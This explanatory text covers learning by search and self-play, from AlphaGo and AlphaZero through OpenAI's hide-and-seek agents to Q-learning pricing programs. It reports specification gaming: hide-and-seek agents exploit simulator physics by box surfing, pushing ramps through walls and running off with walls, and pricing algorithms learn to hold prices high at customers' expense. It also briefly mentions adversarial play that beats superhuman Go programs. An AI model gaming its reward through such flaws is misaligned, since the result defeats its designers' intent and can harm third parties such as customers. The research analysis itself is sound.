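AlphaGo used two neural networks. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, and the value network predicts the winner from a position. Google DeepMind first trained the system on thousands of expert games and then had it play against different versions of itself. According to the *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, the value network was trained on 30 million games of self-play. The slides also explain that the policy network reduces the number of moves to consider at each turn, while the value network reduces the number of turns to look ahead.

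The tree search combines them by repeating four steps thousands of times:

1. Start from the current position and follow the move with the highest score at each turn, until reaching a position that the search has not examined.
2. Use the policy network to give each legal move there a prior, meaning its probability before any search.
3. Estimate who will win from that position. (The 2016 version averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game.)
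4. Pass the estimate back along the path and update the average for every move on it.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that the search has visited most often. The score in step 1 is

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average estimate after move $a$ in position $s$, from the point of view of the player to move, and $P(s,a)$ is the prior. $N(s,a)$ counts visits to the move, and $N(s)$ counts visits to all moves from that position. The designers choose the constant $c$. The second term is larger for moves with a high prior, but it shrinks as the search visits a move and grows slowly while the search visits other moves instead.

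Suppose there are only two moves. The policy network gives a familiar move a prior of 0.99 and an odd one 0.01. Every visit to the familiar move returns 0.1 and every visit to the odd one returns 0.5, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). An untried move is valued at 0, and $c$ is 1.

- After 100 visits, all to the familiar move, it scores $0.1 + 0.99 \times 10/101$, or about 0.20. The odd move scores $0.01 \times 10 = 0.10$, so the search ignores it.
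- After 260 visits, both score about 0.161, with the odd move very slightly ahead, and the search tries it.
- The odd move's average is now 0.5 and its score about 0.58. The search keeps returning to it, and after 521 visits it leads by 261 visits to 260.

With a prior of 1 in 10,000 and the same values, the search would need about a million visits before it tried the odd move once, or about 58,000 if the designers set $c$ to 5. The designers therefore partly control how easily the program departs from its first guess, although nobody chose the move itself.

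In the version that DeepMind described in 2016, the priors came from a network trained to imitate human experts. If the version in Seoul worked the same way, the search and the position estimates outweighed those priors when the program chose move 37. Human games had shaped the program's first guesses, so it isn't quite right to call its decisions free of human tradition and teaching, as a player quoted by Google Arts & Culture did when discussing the move. That description fits AlphaGo's successor better.

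### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero started with random settings and no human games. It played against itself, using the search to choose each move. Training then shifted the network's probability for each move towards the share of visits that move had received, and its predicted results towards the actual ones. In the invented example, the odd move received half of the visits, so training would push its prior up from 0.01 towards 0.5. The next search from a similar position would try the move almost at once and could spend its time looking further ahead. Small discoveries accumulate in this way over millions of games.

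The new program beat an earlier version, AlphaGo Master, by 89 games to 11, as Gobet and Sala (2019) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. Master had itself beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. Superhuman play therefore did not require training on human games.

AlphaGo Zero nevertheless rediscovered much of what humans knew. Joseki are standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board, which players have refined over generations. Silver recalled that, during 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero discovered all the joseki that humans played, then dropped some in favour of its own, which professionals now study.

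Something similar happened when DeepMind applied the same method to chess in a program called AlphaZero. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its network. These concepts were absent before training, and the training used no human games. AlphaZero also came to prefer many of the same first moves as humans, in roughly the same proportions. Most of what these programs learned is therefore within human practice, and move 37 is memorable partly because it was an exception.

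### Measuring novelty in professional Go

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) addresses whether human players learned from the exceptions. It examines more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

- **Quality.** KataGo chose its own best move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move wins 55 percent of the time and the human's 52 percent, the human's move scores 97.
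- **Novelty.** In each game they found the first move that made the sequence so far unlike any earlier game in the collection, and subtracted its number from 60. A game that leaves known paths at move 10 scores 50.

Quality had changed little in 66 years, but it rose markedly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of similar programs in 2017. Novelty also jumped, even though this measure tends to fall as the collection of games grows, because each new game takes longer to differ from earlier ones.

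Copying the programs' moves cannot account for all of the rise in the quality and novelty of human play. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the quality of the rest still rose. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although 99 percent of games have left all known sequences by move 21. When the researchers added 600,000 computer-generated moves to the collection and dated them just before AlphaGo's victory, the rise in novelty hardly changed. Players could still have memorised general patterns that these tests would miss.

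The connection between novelty and quality is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Before AlphaGo, the first move in a game to depart from known sequences of play scored 0.61 points lower on average than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the move number. Afterwards it still scored about 0.09 points lower. These novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, but each game has only one novel move. In a sample of 60 moves per game, it would directly contribute only about 3 percent of the total improvement. Novel moves might contribute more by leading to better positions later, but the comparison doesn't test that.

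A before-and-after comparison also does not show that AI caused the change. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI increased novelty and whether novelty increased quality. Using KataGo to measure quality is another problem, because professionals who trained with similar programs would seem to improve even where they had learned a program's mistakes.

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes stronger causal evidence from a natural experiment: Go players serving in the Korean army, who could not use the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Another study it cites found that quality of play stayed level until a free program appeared in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players gaining most. This timing suggests that having a program to study with mattered more than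 seeing Lee lose.

Over a longer period, the change in openings looks modest. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) classifies 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 by their first two moves. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, then returned to its earlier pace of change. No new families of openings appeared. By comparison, players in the early 1930s had overturned much of the existing theory without computers.

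Beheim's result is compatible with the jump in novelty, because a game can begin with two familiar moves and still depart from known sequences at move 8. Professionals seem to have found new variations within old families of openings. Beheim suggests that the effect was small because centuries of human play had already reached openings close to those the programs tend to play.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

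Shin and colleagues measured a change in human play but could not identify which ideas people had learned from the machine. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero's chess network and teach them to people. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that another player can learn and use, and they represent it as a direction in the network's activations, much as in the Sokoban probes.

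They began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's internal numbers after $t$ moves of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ the numbers after $t$ moves of a rejected one. They looked for a list of weights $v$ such that

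$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t,$$

and preferred lists with few weights other than zero. (A list made up entirely of zeros meets this condition, so a working version also needs some minimum gap.) The result is a quantity that stays higher along the line AlphaZero wants. To capture plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

Many of the resulting directions described only a single position or something that humans already knew, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if the network improved more than it did when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed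 97.6 percent of the candidates.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than patterns from human games did. That removed another 27.1 percent. The test measures human knowledge only indirectly, because AlphaZero's network learned from its own games and may represent them in finer detail even where human players understand the same ideas.

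The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without verbal explanation. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

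| Grandmaster (anonymised) | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn's advance. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, but Schut and colleagues see the novelty in how AlphaZero combines it with the long-term sacrifice. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four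 puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

Other concepts did not transfer. The study's 2023 preprint describes one about gaining space while a pawn down. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected it in a later one, expecting Black to keep the extra pawn. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

Together the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the rises and falls they report imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still more than twice that figure, so it probably isn't just chance.

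What the grandmasters learned is less certain. When Schut and colleagues taught the student network, they compared the concept with random positions from AlphaZero's games, but no grandmaster studied random positions. The players may therefore have learned only to expect strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players at this level already search for such moves and are harder to prime. The experiment, which they call a proof of concept, is good evidence that experts can learn something from AlphaZero's lines, but weaker evidence that they learned the 13 concepts.

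### Positions that self-play does not reach

A program that finds moves beyond human practice may still understand some positions less well than humans do. Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With ‘Artificial Brainstorming’* describes a test of AlphaZero on 53 chess puzzles in the style of the mathematician Roger Penrose. In Penrose's original puzzle, Black has far more powerful pieces, but they stand in awkward places. An experienced human can steer the game to a draw, while strong programs judge Black to be clearly ahead. AlphaZero solved fewer than 4 percent of the set.

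Tom Zahavy and colleagues at DeepMind then trained AlphaZero on self-play games that started from the puzzle positions instead of the normal opening position. It now solved 96 percent of the puzzles. The network and the learning method could evidently handle such positions, but they had not come up in ordinary games. The researchers also combined up to ten versions of AlphaZero trained to play differently. This group solved more than half of the Penrose puzzles and won most of its matches against the original program.

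Opponents can exploit the same weakness in whole games. Researchers have found odd styles of play that beat superhuman Go programs but that a weak human player could defeat. In published tests, retraining the programs has stopped known attacks but has not reliably stopped new ones.

The way the programs learn helps explain these failures. In self-play, both sides choose moves that the current network and search rate highly, so training concentrates on the positions those moves produce. The search can correct a poor first guess, as it did in the invented example, but only if the position estimates are sound. If the value network's estimates are wrong for a whole type of position, searching further ahead may only lead to more positions of that type. A program can therefore play a brilliant move in a game between strong players and still misjudge other legal positions. The Breakout agents that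 could open only one tunnel had a much narrower habit, but their training had also left gaps that ordinary play did not reveal.

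## Hide-and-seek: six strategies from one reward

When AlphaGo Zero played against itself, its opponent kept improving, but the board and the stones stayed the same. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI used self-play in a world that the players could rearrange. They trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among boxes, ramps and walls, and rewarded only hiding and finding. The agents went through six strategies, and the researchers had not expected the last two.

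### The rules

Each team has one to three agents, and a game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 steps the seekers cannot move and nobody earns anything, which gives the hiders time to run away or move things around. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. If the seekers see someone in a share $p$ of those steps, each seeker's total, before discounting, is

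$$144\,(2p - 1),$$

and each hider's total is the same number with the sign reversed. At $p = 0.75$, a seeker ends the game with 72 points and a hider with −72.

An agent can move across the floor, turn, grab an object in front of it and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents receive information about an object only if it is in front of them and nothing blocks the view. The rooms and walls vary randomly between games. Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp. They were trained with PPO, which also trained Foley and colleagues' Breakout agents.

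### Six phases

The strategies appeared in this order:

1. Seekers learned to chase and hiders learned to run away. Neither side made use of the objects.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders learned to build forts by moving boxes into gaps and locking them. Chasing no longer worked, because the seekers could not see into a fort or unlock it.
3. After another 75 million games, seekers learned to push a ramp up to the fort, climb it and jump in. Closed walls no longer protected the hiders.
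4. About 10 million games later, hiders learned to take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. The seekers could still climb a locked ramp, but it no longer led anywhere useful.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, get onto the box and ride it to the fort. The researchers called this box surfing.
6. Hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building.

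Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* puts the sixth phase at 458 million games. The gaps between phases vary a lot, probably because some strategies were harder to learn than others. Hiders could already carry and lock objects when they needed a ramp defence, so they only had to do the same to the ramps. Surfing requires a seeker to do several things in the right order, and none of them earns a reward until the seeker can see over the wall.

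Baker and colleagues wrote afterwards that they had believed the ramp defence would be the last stage. This recollection is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand, but other accounts agree with it. According to Quanta Magazine, the team had predicted chasing and fort-building, and none of the first four strategies surprised them. Baker told the magazine that they "were not expecting" box surfing. OpenAI acknowledged in a post that the researchers did not know their environment supported some of the strategies. Nobody programmed any of the six strategies as a rule, but the first four were largely foreseeable.

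### The arms race

The reward never changed, so the pressure to find new strategies had to come from the other team. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) calls this an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another as they adapt. The problems get harder over time, as in a teacher's curriculum, but each new problem is whatever the opponent has just learned to do.

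They illustrate the need for an opponent with a one-player version of Go, where the player tries to surround as much of the board as possible with black stones. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge. Once a learner has found it, there is nothing left to learn unless a second player is added, which turns the exercise into Go.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the mechanism could work in hide-and-seek. Each entry is the share of steps in which the seekers see a hider, so a higher number is better for the seekers and worse for the hiders.

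| Hiders' strategy | Seekers chase | Seekers use ramps |
|---|---|---|
| Run away | 75% | 60% |
| Build a fort | 10% | 80% |
| Lock the ramps, then build a fort | 15% | 10% |

If the hiders run and the seekers chase, the hiders can cut their exposure from 75 to 10 percent by building a fort. Ramps are useless against runners, but against a fort they raise the hiders' exposure from 10 to 80 percent. The hiders then do best by locking the ramps. Each time, one team's best strategy becomes a bad one because the other team has changed its own.

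Leibo and colleagues call the result "exploration by exploitation". An agent doesn't need a separate incentive to try new things, because when its old behaviours stop earning reward, it tries others just by continuing to seek reward.

An arms race can also cycle through old strategies instead of producing new ones. In the bottom row of the table, seekers do slightly better by chasing instead of using ramps (15 percent against 10). Hiders can then save time by leaving the ramps unlocked, which lowers their exposure from 15 to 10 percent. Ramps become useful again, and the cycle repeats. Leibo and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, and warn that learners can fall into such a cycle if they forget how to beat old strategies. Successful self-play systems therefore usually train against a varied set of earlier opponents as well as the latest one.

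The hide-and-seek agents seem to have avoided this loop. When the seekers began surfing, they used ramps that the hiders had locked at the edge, so the hiders had kept up their ramp defence for about 270 million games.

### Why a seeker can ride a box

Surfing depends on how the simulator moves the agents. A person walks by pushing the ground backwards, and the ground pushes the person forwards. The simulated agents have no legs, and their movement action applies a force directly to their own bodies, whether or not they are on the ground.

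On the floor, this shortcut looks much like walking. On top of a box, it doesn't. A person who stands on a box and tries to drive it forwards pushes it backwards with their feet exactly as hard as it pushes them forwards. If they hold on to the box, the two forces cancel and give the pair no steady push. In the simulator, the force $F$ on the agent has no matching force in the other direction. An agent of mass $m$ that grabs a box of mass $M$ beneath it therefore accelerates together with the box according to

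$$(m + M)\,a = F - \text{friction},$$

and if $F$ is larger than the friction, they slide across the arena.

Agents need a ramp to climb onto a box. In the fourth strategy, the hiders made the ramps immovable to keep them away from the fort, but the boxes could still move, so the seekers took a box to a ramp.

### Earlier and stranger exploits

Before box surfing, the agents had already used the world in a way its builders had not intended. In early versions, the play area had no boundary. Dharna and colleagues, drawing on OpenAI's post and on their co-author Jeff Clune, report that hiders learned to use their head start to grab a wall and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The builders put walls around the play area and added a penalty for going too far outside it.

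Accounts differ on how common this was. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way. The technology site Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, says hiders ran off with a box only "in rare cases", when there was no penalty for leaving. The two accounts may describe different builds of the game, but in both, an unbounded world allowed the trick. The penalty remained in the published reward.

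Hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner of the boundary wall at a certain angle, it passed through the wall and out of the game. Removing the ramp was an even more complete defence than locking it. Seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle launched them into the air.

### Strategy or simulator fault

Dharna and colleagues class surfing as exploiting a bug. They argue that the designers wanted creative strategies like those a human player might try, without relying on flaws in the physics. But Baker and colleagues count surfing as one of the six strategies, and Baker called it exciting.

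Much of the disagreement about surfing is over what the experiment was for. Surfing is a good strategy if the aim was to produce agents that play this game well. A surfing seeker does see the hiders, which the reward was meant to encourage, whereas the looping boat in CoastRunners never finished its race. But if the aim was to produce behaviour that could work in the physical world, surfing is a failure, because a robot could not copy it.

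"Bug" also covers different kinds of faults. A ramp that passes through a wall breaks the simulator's rule that walls are solid. Surfing follows the movement rule exactly as written, but the designers had not considered how that rule would work for an agent on top of a box. Surfing is therefore closer to an unforeseen consequence of the rules than to a malfunction, though it is still a poor imitation of physics.

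The classification affects how impressive the total of six looks. The last two phases both depend on the movement rule, because hiders would have no reason to lock spare boxes if nobody could ride them. Researchers could test this explanation by letting agents push themselves only while touching the floor. If it is right, a trained seeker would still climb onto the box but would then get stuck there. If new agents trained with this restriction stopped at four phases, the researchers' original expectation would have been correct for the environment they thought they had built.

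### Reward and movement as measures

Average reward is a poor measure of whether such agents are improving, because one team's gain is the other's loss. If both teams get better at the same rate, the average stays flat, just as it would if both had stopped learning. Ratings such as Elo, which chess players use, compare new versions of an agent with old ones. They can show that it has improved, but not whether it has learned something new or is doing the same thing more skilfully.

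Baker and colleagues therefore also tracked how far the objects moved. These measures of behaviour rise and fall as the strategies change, but they are also ambiguous. A ramp that ends up ten metres from where it started might have been moved to attack a fort or to defend one, and total movement doesn't record the direction. Researchers could add a statistic for each strategy, such as the distance from a ramp to the nearest fort, but they would have to notice the strategy first. As OpenAI points out, designing enough measures becomes difficult and resource-intensive in larger worlds.

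### Comparison with a reward for novelty

To test whether agents would learn similar skills without opponents, the team also trained agents with count-based exploration, which counts how often an agent has visited each state and gives larger rewards for reaching rarely visited ones. The designer chooses what defines a state. In the simplest version, the state included only the boxes' positions on the floor, so the agent could earn a reward only by moving boxes to new places. In a fuller version, it included everything that the hide-and-seek agents observe.

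The hide-and-seek agents built shelters, while the novelty-seeking agents moved objects about without any obvious purpose. As the state description grew more detailed, the novelty-seeking agents interacted with the objects less. This makes sense because an agent whose state includes its own position and speed can reach new states just by wandering around. Whidden's Pokémon agent had found an equally easy source of novelty in the animated water.

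OpenAI concludes that competition is the more promising way to produce skills that people recognise as useful. The comparison supports this only in part. The novelty-seeking agents had nobody to hide from, so they had little reason to build a shelter. The researchers also judged the behaviour largely by how easily humans could interpret it, which favours a game that humans already play. The experiment does show that movable objects alone are not enough to produce fort-building.

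### Five transfer tests

A better test of a skill is whether an agent can use it on a different task. Baker and colleagues took agents that had learned hide-and-seek and trained them on five new tasks. They compared these agents with agents that had first trained on count-based exploration and agents that started from scratch.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
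|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Predict how many objects have gone to the left and right | Slightly worse than exploration training |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock several boxes in the right order | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from a blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
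| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as from scratch, learned slightly more slowly |

The agents had built shelters in millions of games, but when they had to protect a cylinder instead of themselves, they did no better than a network with no earlier experience of boxes. OpenAI writes that the agents have the "latent skill" to place objects precisely, but that a small amount of extra training is not enough for them to use it in other contexts.

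Baker and colleagues suspect that the network stores its skills in a tangled form that is hard to adapt. They conjecture that the three modest gains came from reusing what the network had learned about perception, and that success on the other two tasks would have required reusing the skills themselves. The tests don't separate these possibilities. Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the behaviour seemed humanlike but it was unclear whether the agents organised their knowledge in a humanlike way.

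The failure differs from that of the Breakout agents, which could open a tunnel in only one place. The hide-and-seek agents coped with new rooms in every game, so they had not simply memorised a route, but they could not easily use the same ability to earn a different reward. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist who was not on the team, asked in the same article whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to give them the ability to solve new problems on the spot. Based on these results, the agents look much more like they were fitted to one niche.

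### How much the designers specified indirectly

The training set-up strongly affected how far the agents got. A training algorithm adjusts the network after each batch of experience, and larger batches give a more reliable estimate of which actions helped. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000, the agents did not reach the ramp defence within the number of games the researchers allowed. From 32,000 upwards, batch size made little difference to the number of games needed, though training took less time with bigger batches. The runs with smaller batches might have reached the ramp defence eventually, but someone who had run only those would have reported fewer strategies.

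When Baker and colleagues made the worlds less random, fewer of the six phases appeared. They did not establish exactly why. One possible reason is that, under the game's rules, a seeker can surf only if the hiders leave a box unlocked and within reach, which happens much more often in some arrangements of the world than in others.

The designers also chose objects that suited the strategies. Ramps let agents climb over walls. Forts are worth building because seekers can't undo the hiders' locks. If they could, they would open a fort instead of looking for a ramp. The 96 free steps give the hiders time to build. Someone who read these rules carefully could predict the first four phases, as the team more or less did.

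The designers supplied the parts and the incentive, but the agents still had to discover the sequences of pushes, turns and locks that make a box into a barricade. The same parts also allow other solutions, and an appendix to the paper describes hiders that learned to trap the seekers instead. The designers' choices indirectly specified the strategies, but less closely from the first phase to the fifth. Chasing follows almost directly from the reward, forts and ramps follow from the objects, and surfing follows from a detail of the simulated physics that nobody had connected with the game.

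Wojciech Jaśkowski, who worked at the Swiss AI company Nnaisense, was unimpressed for a different reason. He told Quanta Magazine that he saw no groundbreaking methods, and asked whether the result was surprising after similar successes in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. The learning method was indeed standard. The novelty was in the environment, where agents came to depend on tools without being directly rewarded for using them.

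### A pretrained agent plays the game

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, October 2026) returned to hide-and-seek with agents that used GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that had already learned from a vast amount of text and other data. The 2019 agents had started with random networks.

Most of the set-up changed as well. A single hider prepares the scene, then a single seeker takes its turn. Each sees only first-person video, which a neural network generates from the simulator's geometry, and acts by writing short Python programs. Neither receives object coordinates, which the 2019 agents had used directly. The hider and seeker learn without any change to the model's weights. After every round of five games, they each review what happened and add notes to a "playbook", which they read before the next round.

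Both playbooks started empty. By round 4, hiders were building shelters from panels, and by round 10, seekers were carrying a ramp to a wall and climbing over. In one game, a seeker's first jump fell short, so it moved the ramp closer and tried again. Those ten rounds took 50 games, whereas the 2019 seekers played roughly 100 million before they used ramps.

The abstract calls this a "substantial gain in learning efficiency", but the main text rightly warns against treating the figures as a direct ratio, because the two counts measure different achievements. The 2019 agents had to discover that an object could block a view or give access to a higher place. GPT-6 Astra already had general knowledge of walls and ramps, and had to learn how to position them using a camera and a few lines of code. It may also have read about the original experiment, which was widely reported.

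If a network with no experience of ramps starts using one, the strategy must have come from the game and the training. A pretrained model may instead have got the idea from its earlier training, so its use of a ramp in the game shows only that it can carry the idea out. Even the matching order, shelters first and ramps second, is weak evidence of a similar arms race, because climbing into a shelter is useless until someone has built one.

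Chi and colleagues highlight agents building cover, crossing a wall by ramp and correcting a failed jump, all of which a person might think of before playing. A world with unfamiliar rules would test the pretrained agents better. Box surfing would be a good test, since ordinary knowledge of boxes suggests that it should not work.

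## Pricing algorithms: high prices without an instruction to collude

In hide-and-seek, one team's gain was the other's loss, but two shops selling similar goods both earn more if both charge more, at their customers' expense. Sellers have traditionally arranged this by secret agreement. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether pricing programs could arrive at higher prices without such an agreement.

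In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs had no instruction to cooperate and no way to exchange messages, but they earned most of the extra profit that a monopolist could have made. Other researchers have reproduced the high prices many times but disagree about what keeps them high.

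### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Each seller offers one product, which costs 1 to make. In every period, both choose a price at the same moment. Customers buy from one seller, from the other or from neither, and the share who buy from seller 1 is

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/\mu}}{e^{(2-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(2-p_2)/\mu} + 1}, \qquad \mu = 0.25.$$

The 2 represents the product's quality, and the 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. A smaller $\mu$ would make customers switch more readily for a lower price. Seller 1's reward is its profit, $(p_1 - 1)\,q_1$.

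The competitive benchmark, about 1.473, is the Nash equilibrium price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its own price. The monopoly benchmark, about 1.925, is the price that maximizes the two sellers' combined profit. If both sellers moved from the competitive price to the monopoly price, the share of customers who buy nothing would rise from 6 to 27 percent.

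In Calvano and colleagues' simulation, each seller chooses from 15 equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. It remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so it can face $15 \times 15 = 225$ situations. It stores 3,375 estimates, one of the return for each price in each situation, and updates them with the Q-learning rule that DQN used in Breakout. The discount factor is 0.95.

At first the sellers choose prices at random. In period $t$, a seller picks a random price with probability $e^{-\beta t}$, and otherwise charges the price with the highest estimate. In the main experiment $\beta$ was $4 \times 10^{-6}$, so a seller still picked at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, but only 2 percent after a million.

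A run ended when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods. This took between about 400,000 and several million periods, depending on how much the sellers explored. With mid-range settings, the average was 850,000 periods, or about eight years if the sellers changed their prices every five minutes.

### The profit-gain index

To measure how far the sellers had moved from competition towards monopoly, Calvano and colleagues used the index

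$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per seller at the end of a run, $\pi^N$ the profit at the competitive price and $\pi^M$ the profit at the monopoly price. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly.

In one common outcome, both sellers charged 1.78. By the demand formula, each then serves 41 percent of customers and earns 0.323 per period. The competitive profit is 0.223 and the monopoly profit 0.3375, so

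$$\Delta = \frac{0.323 - 0.223}{0.3375 - 0.223} \approx 0.87.$$

The average over 1,000 runs was 0.85. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 when the researchers varied the learning rate and the amount of exploration. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

Some later studies apply the same formula to prices instead of profits. A price of 1.78 then scores only 0.68, because profit barely changes near the monopoly price. The same result can therefore score quite differently under the two versions.

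The owners wanted profit, so from their point of view high prices are not reward hacking. Customers and competition authorities do not want this behaviour, but the reward does not include their interests.

### Why retaliation can sustain high prices

In a single period, a seller can earn more by undercutting a rival's high price. If the rival charges 1.78, the seller earns 0.323 by matching that price, but does best by charging about 1.60, which earns it 0.355.

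If the rival responds reliably, one period of retaliation is enough to make undercutting unprofitable. Suppose one period of undercutting leads both sellers to charge the competitive price in the next. The seller that undercut then earns 0.223 instead of 0.323. After discounting, it loses $0.95 \times 0.100 = 0.095$, about three times what it gained by undercutting.

More generally, let $G$ be the one-time gain from undercutting and $L$ the loss in each later period. If the retaliation lasts for ever, undercutting doesn't pay as long as

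$$G \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,L,$$

where $\delta$ is the discount factor. With the numbers above, any $\delta$ over about 0.24 is enough.

Retaliation requires memory, because a seller can respond only to past prices it has stored. It also deters only a seller that gives weight to future profit. Calvano and colleagues tested these two conditions separately. When they removed memory, the profit gain was only slightly above the 0.12 that can arise just from rounding the competitive price up to the next price on the grid. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the gain fell to 0.16.

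### The forced price cut

The researchers then tested the trained sellers by forcing one to cut its price, for one period, to the level most profitable in the short run. Afterward, both sellers followed their learned rules again.

In the next period, the rival also cut its price. The seller that had made the forced cut kept its price low, even though its rival's last price had been high. Both prices then returned to their earlier levels, usually within five to seven periods. When the rival's starting price was 1.78, it dropped its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced cut lowered the total discounted profit of the seller that made it, typically by 3 to 4 percent.

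Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts, because after a small forced cut, both prices fell even further before recovering. They argued that this pattern makes sense as punishment but would be unlikely in a system that was only settling back to its resting point. They never saw permanent retaliation. Random exploration during training would eventually have set off a price war, and sellers that retaliated permanently would have been stuck in it.

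They also checked whether each seller's rule was the best reply to its rival's in the situations that arose in normal play. This was true of both sellers in about half of the runs. Across all runs, sellers gave up an average of 0.2 percent of profit by not choosing the best reply.

### High prices where punishment is impossible

A 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak had already given reason to doubt that punishment keeps prices high. It looked at Q-learning firms that chose how much to produce. The firms cut output, which raises prices. They cut it even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future, so they could not have been responding to the threat of punishment.

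*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) examines such a case, with two sellers offering identical products that cost 2 to make. Customers buy from the cheaper seller and will pay up to 10, so the monopoly price is 10 and the competitive price is about 2.1. Each seller's algorithm has no memory and maximizes only current profit.

When each seller updated only its estimate for the price it had just charged, the median final price in 100 runs was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. In another version, each seller also calculated what every other price would have earned against the rival's price and updated all its estimates. All 100 runs then ended at 2.13.

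An invented example shows how the sellers in the first version get stuck. Suppose both charge 8. They share the customers and earn $(8-2)/2 = 3$ each. A seller could earn 5.90 by charging 7.90 and taking every customer. But it may have tried 7.90 earlier, when the rival was charging 5, and sold nothing. If its profit estimate for 7.90 has fallen to 1 and its estimates for the other prices are also below 3, it will keep charging 8. The estimate for 7.90 can't recover because the seller updates it only when it charges 7.90.

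Asker and colleagues set all of these sellers' starting estimates above any possible profit. The sellers tried different prices without exploring at random, because each price earned less than its estimate and the seller then moved on to another. Adding 10,000 periods of random exploration lowered the median price to between 4.15 and 8.03, depending on how often the sellers explored. Prices fell further when the sellers could assume that customers would not buy more at a higher price, and no run then ended above 3.84.

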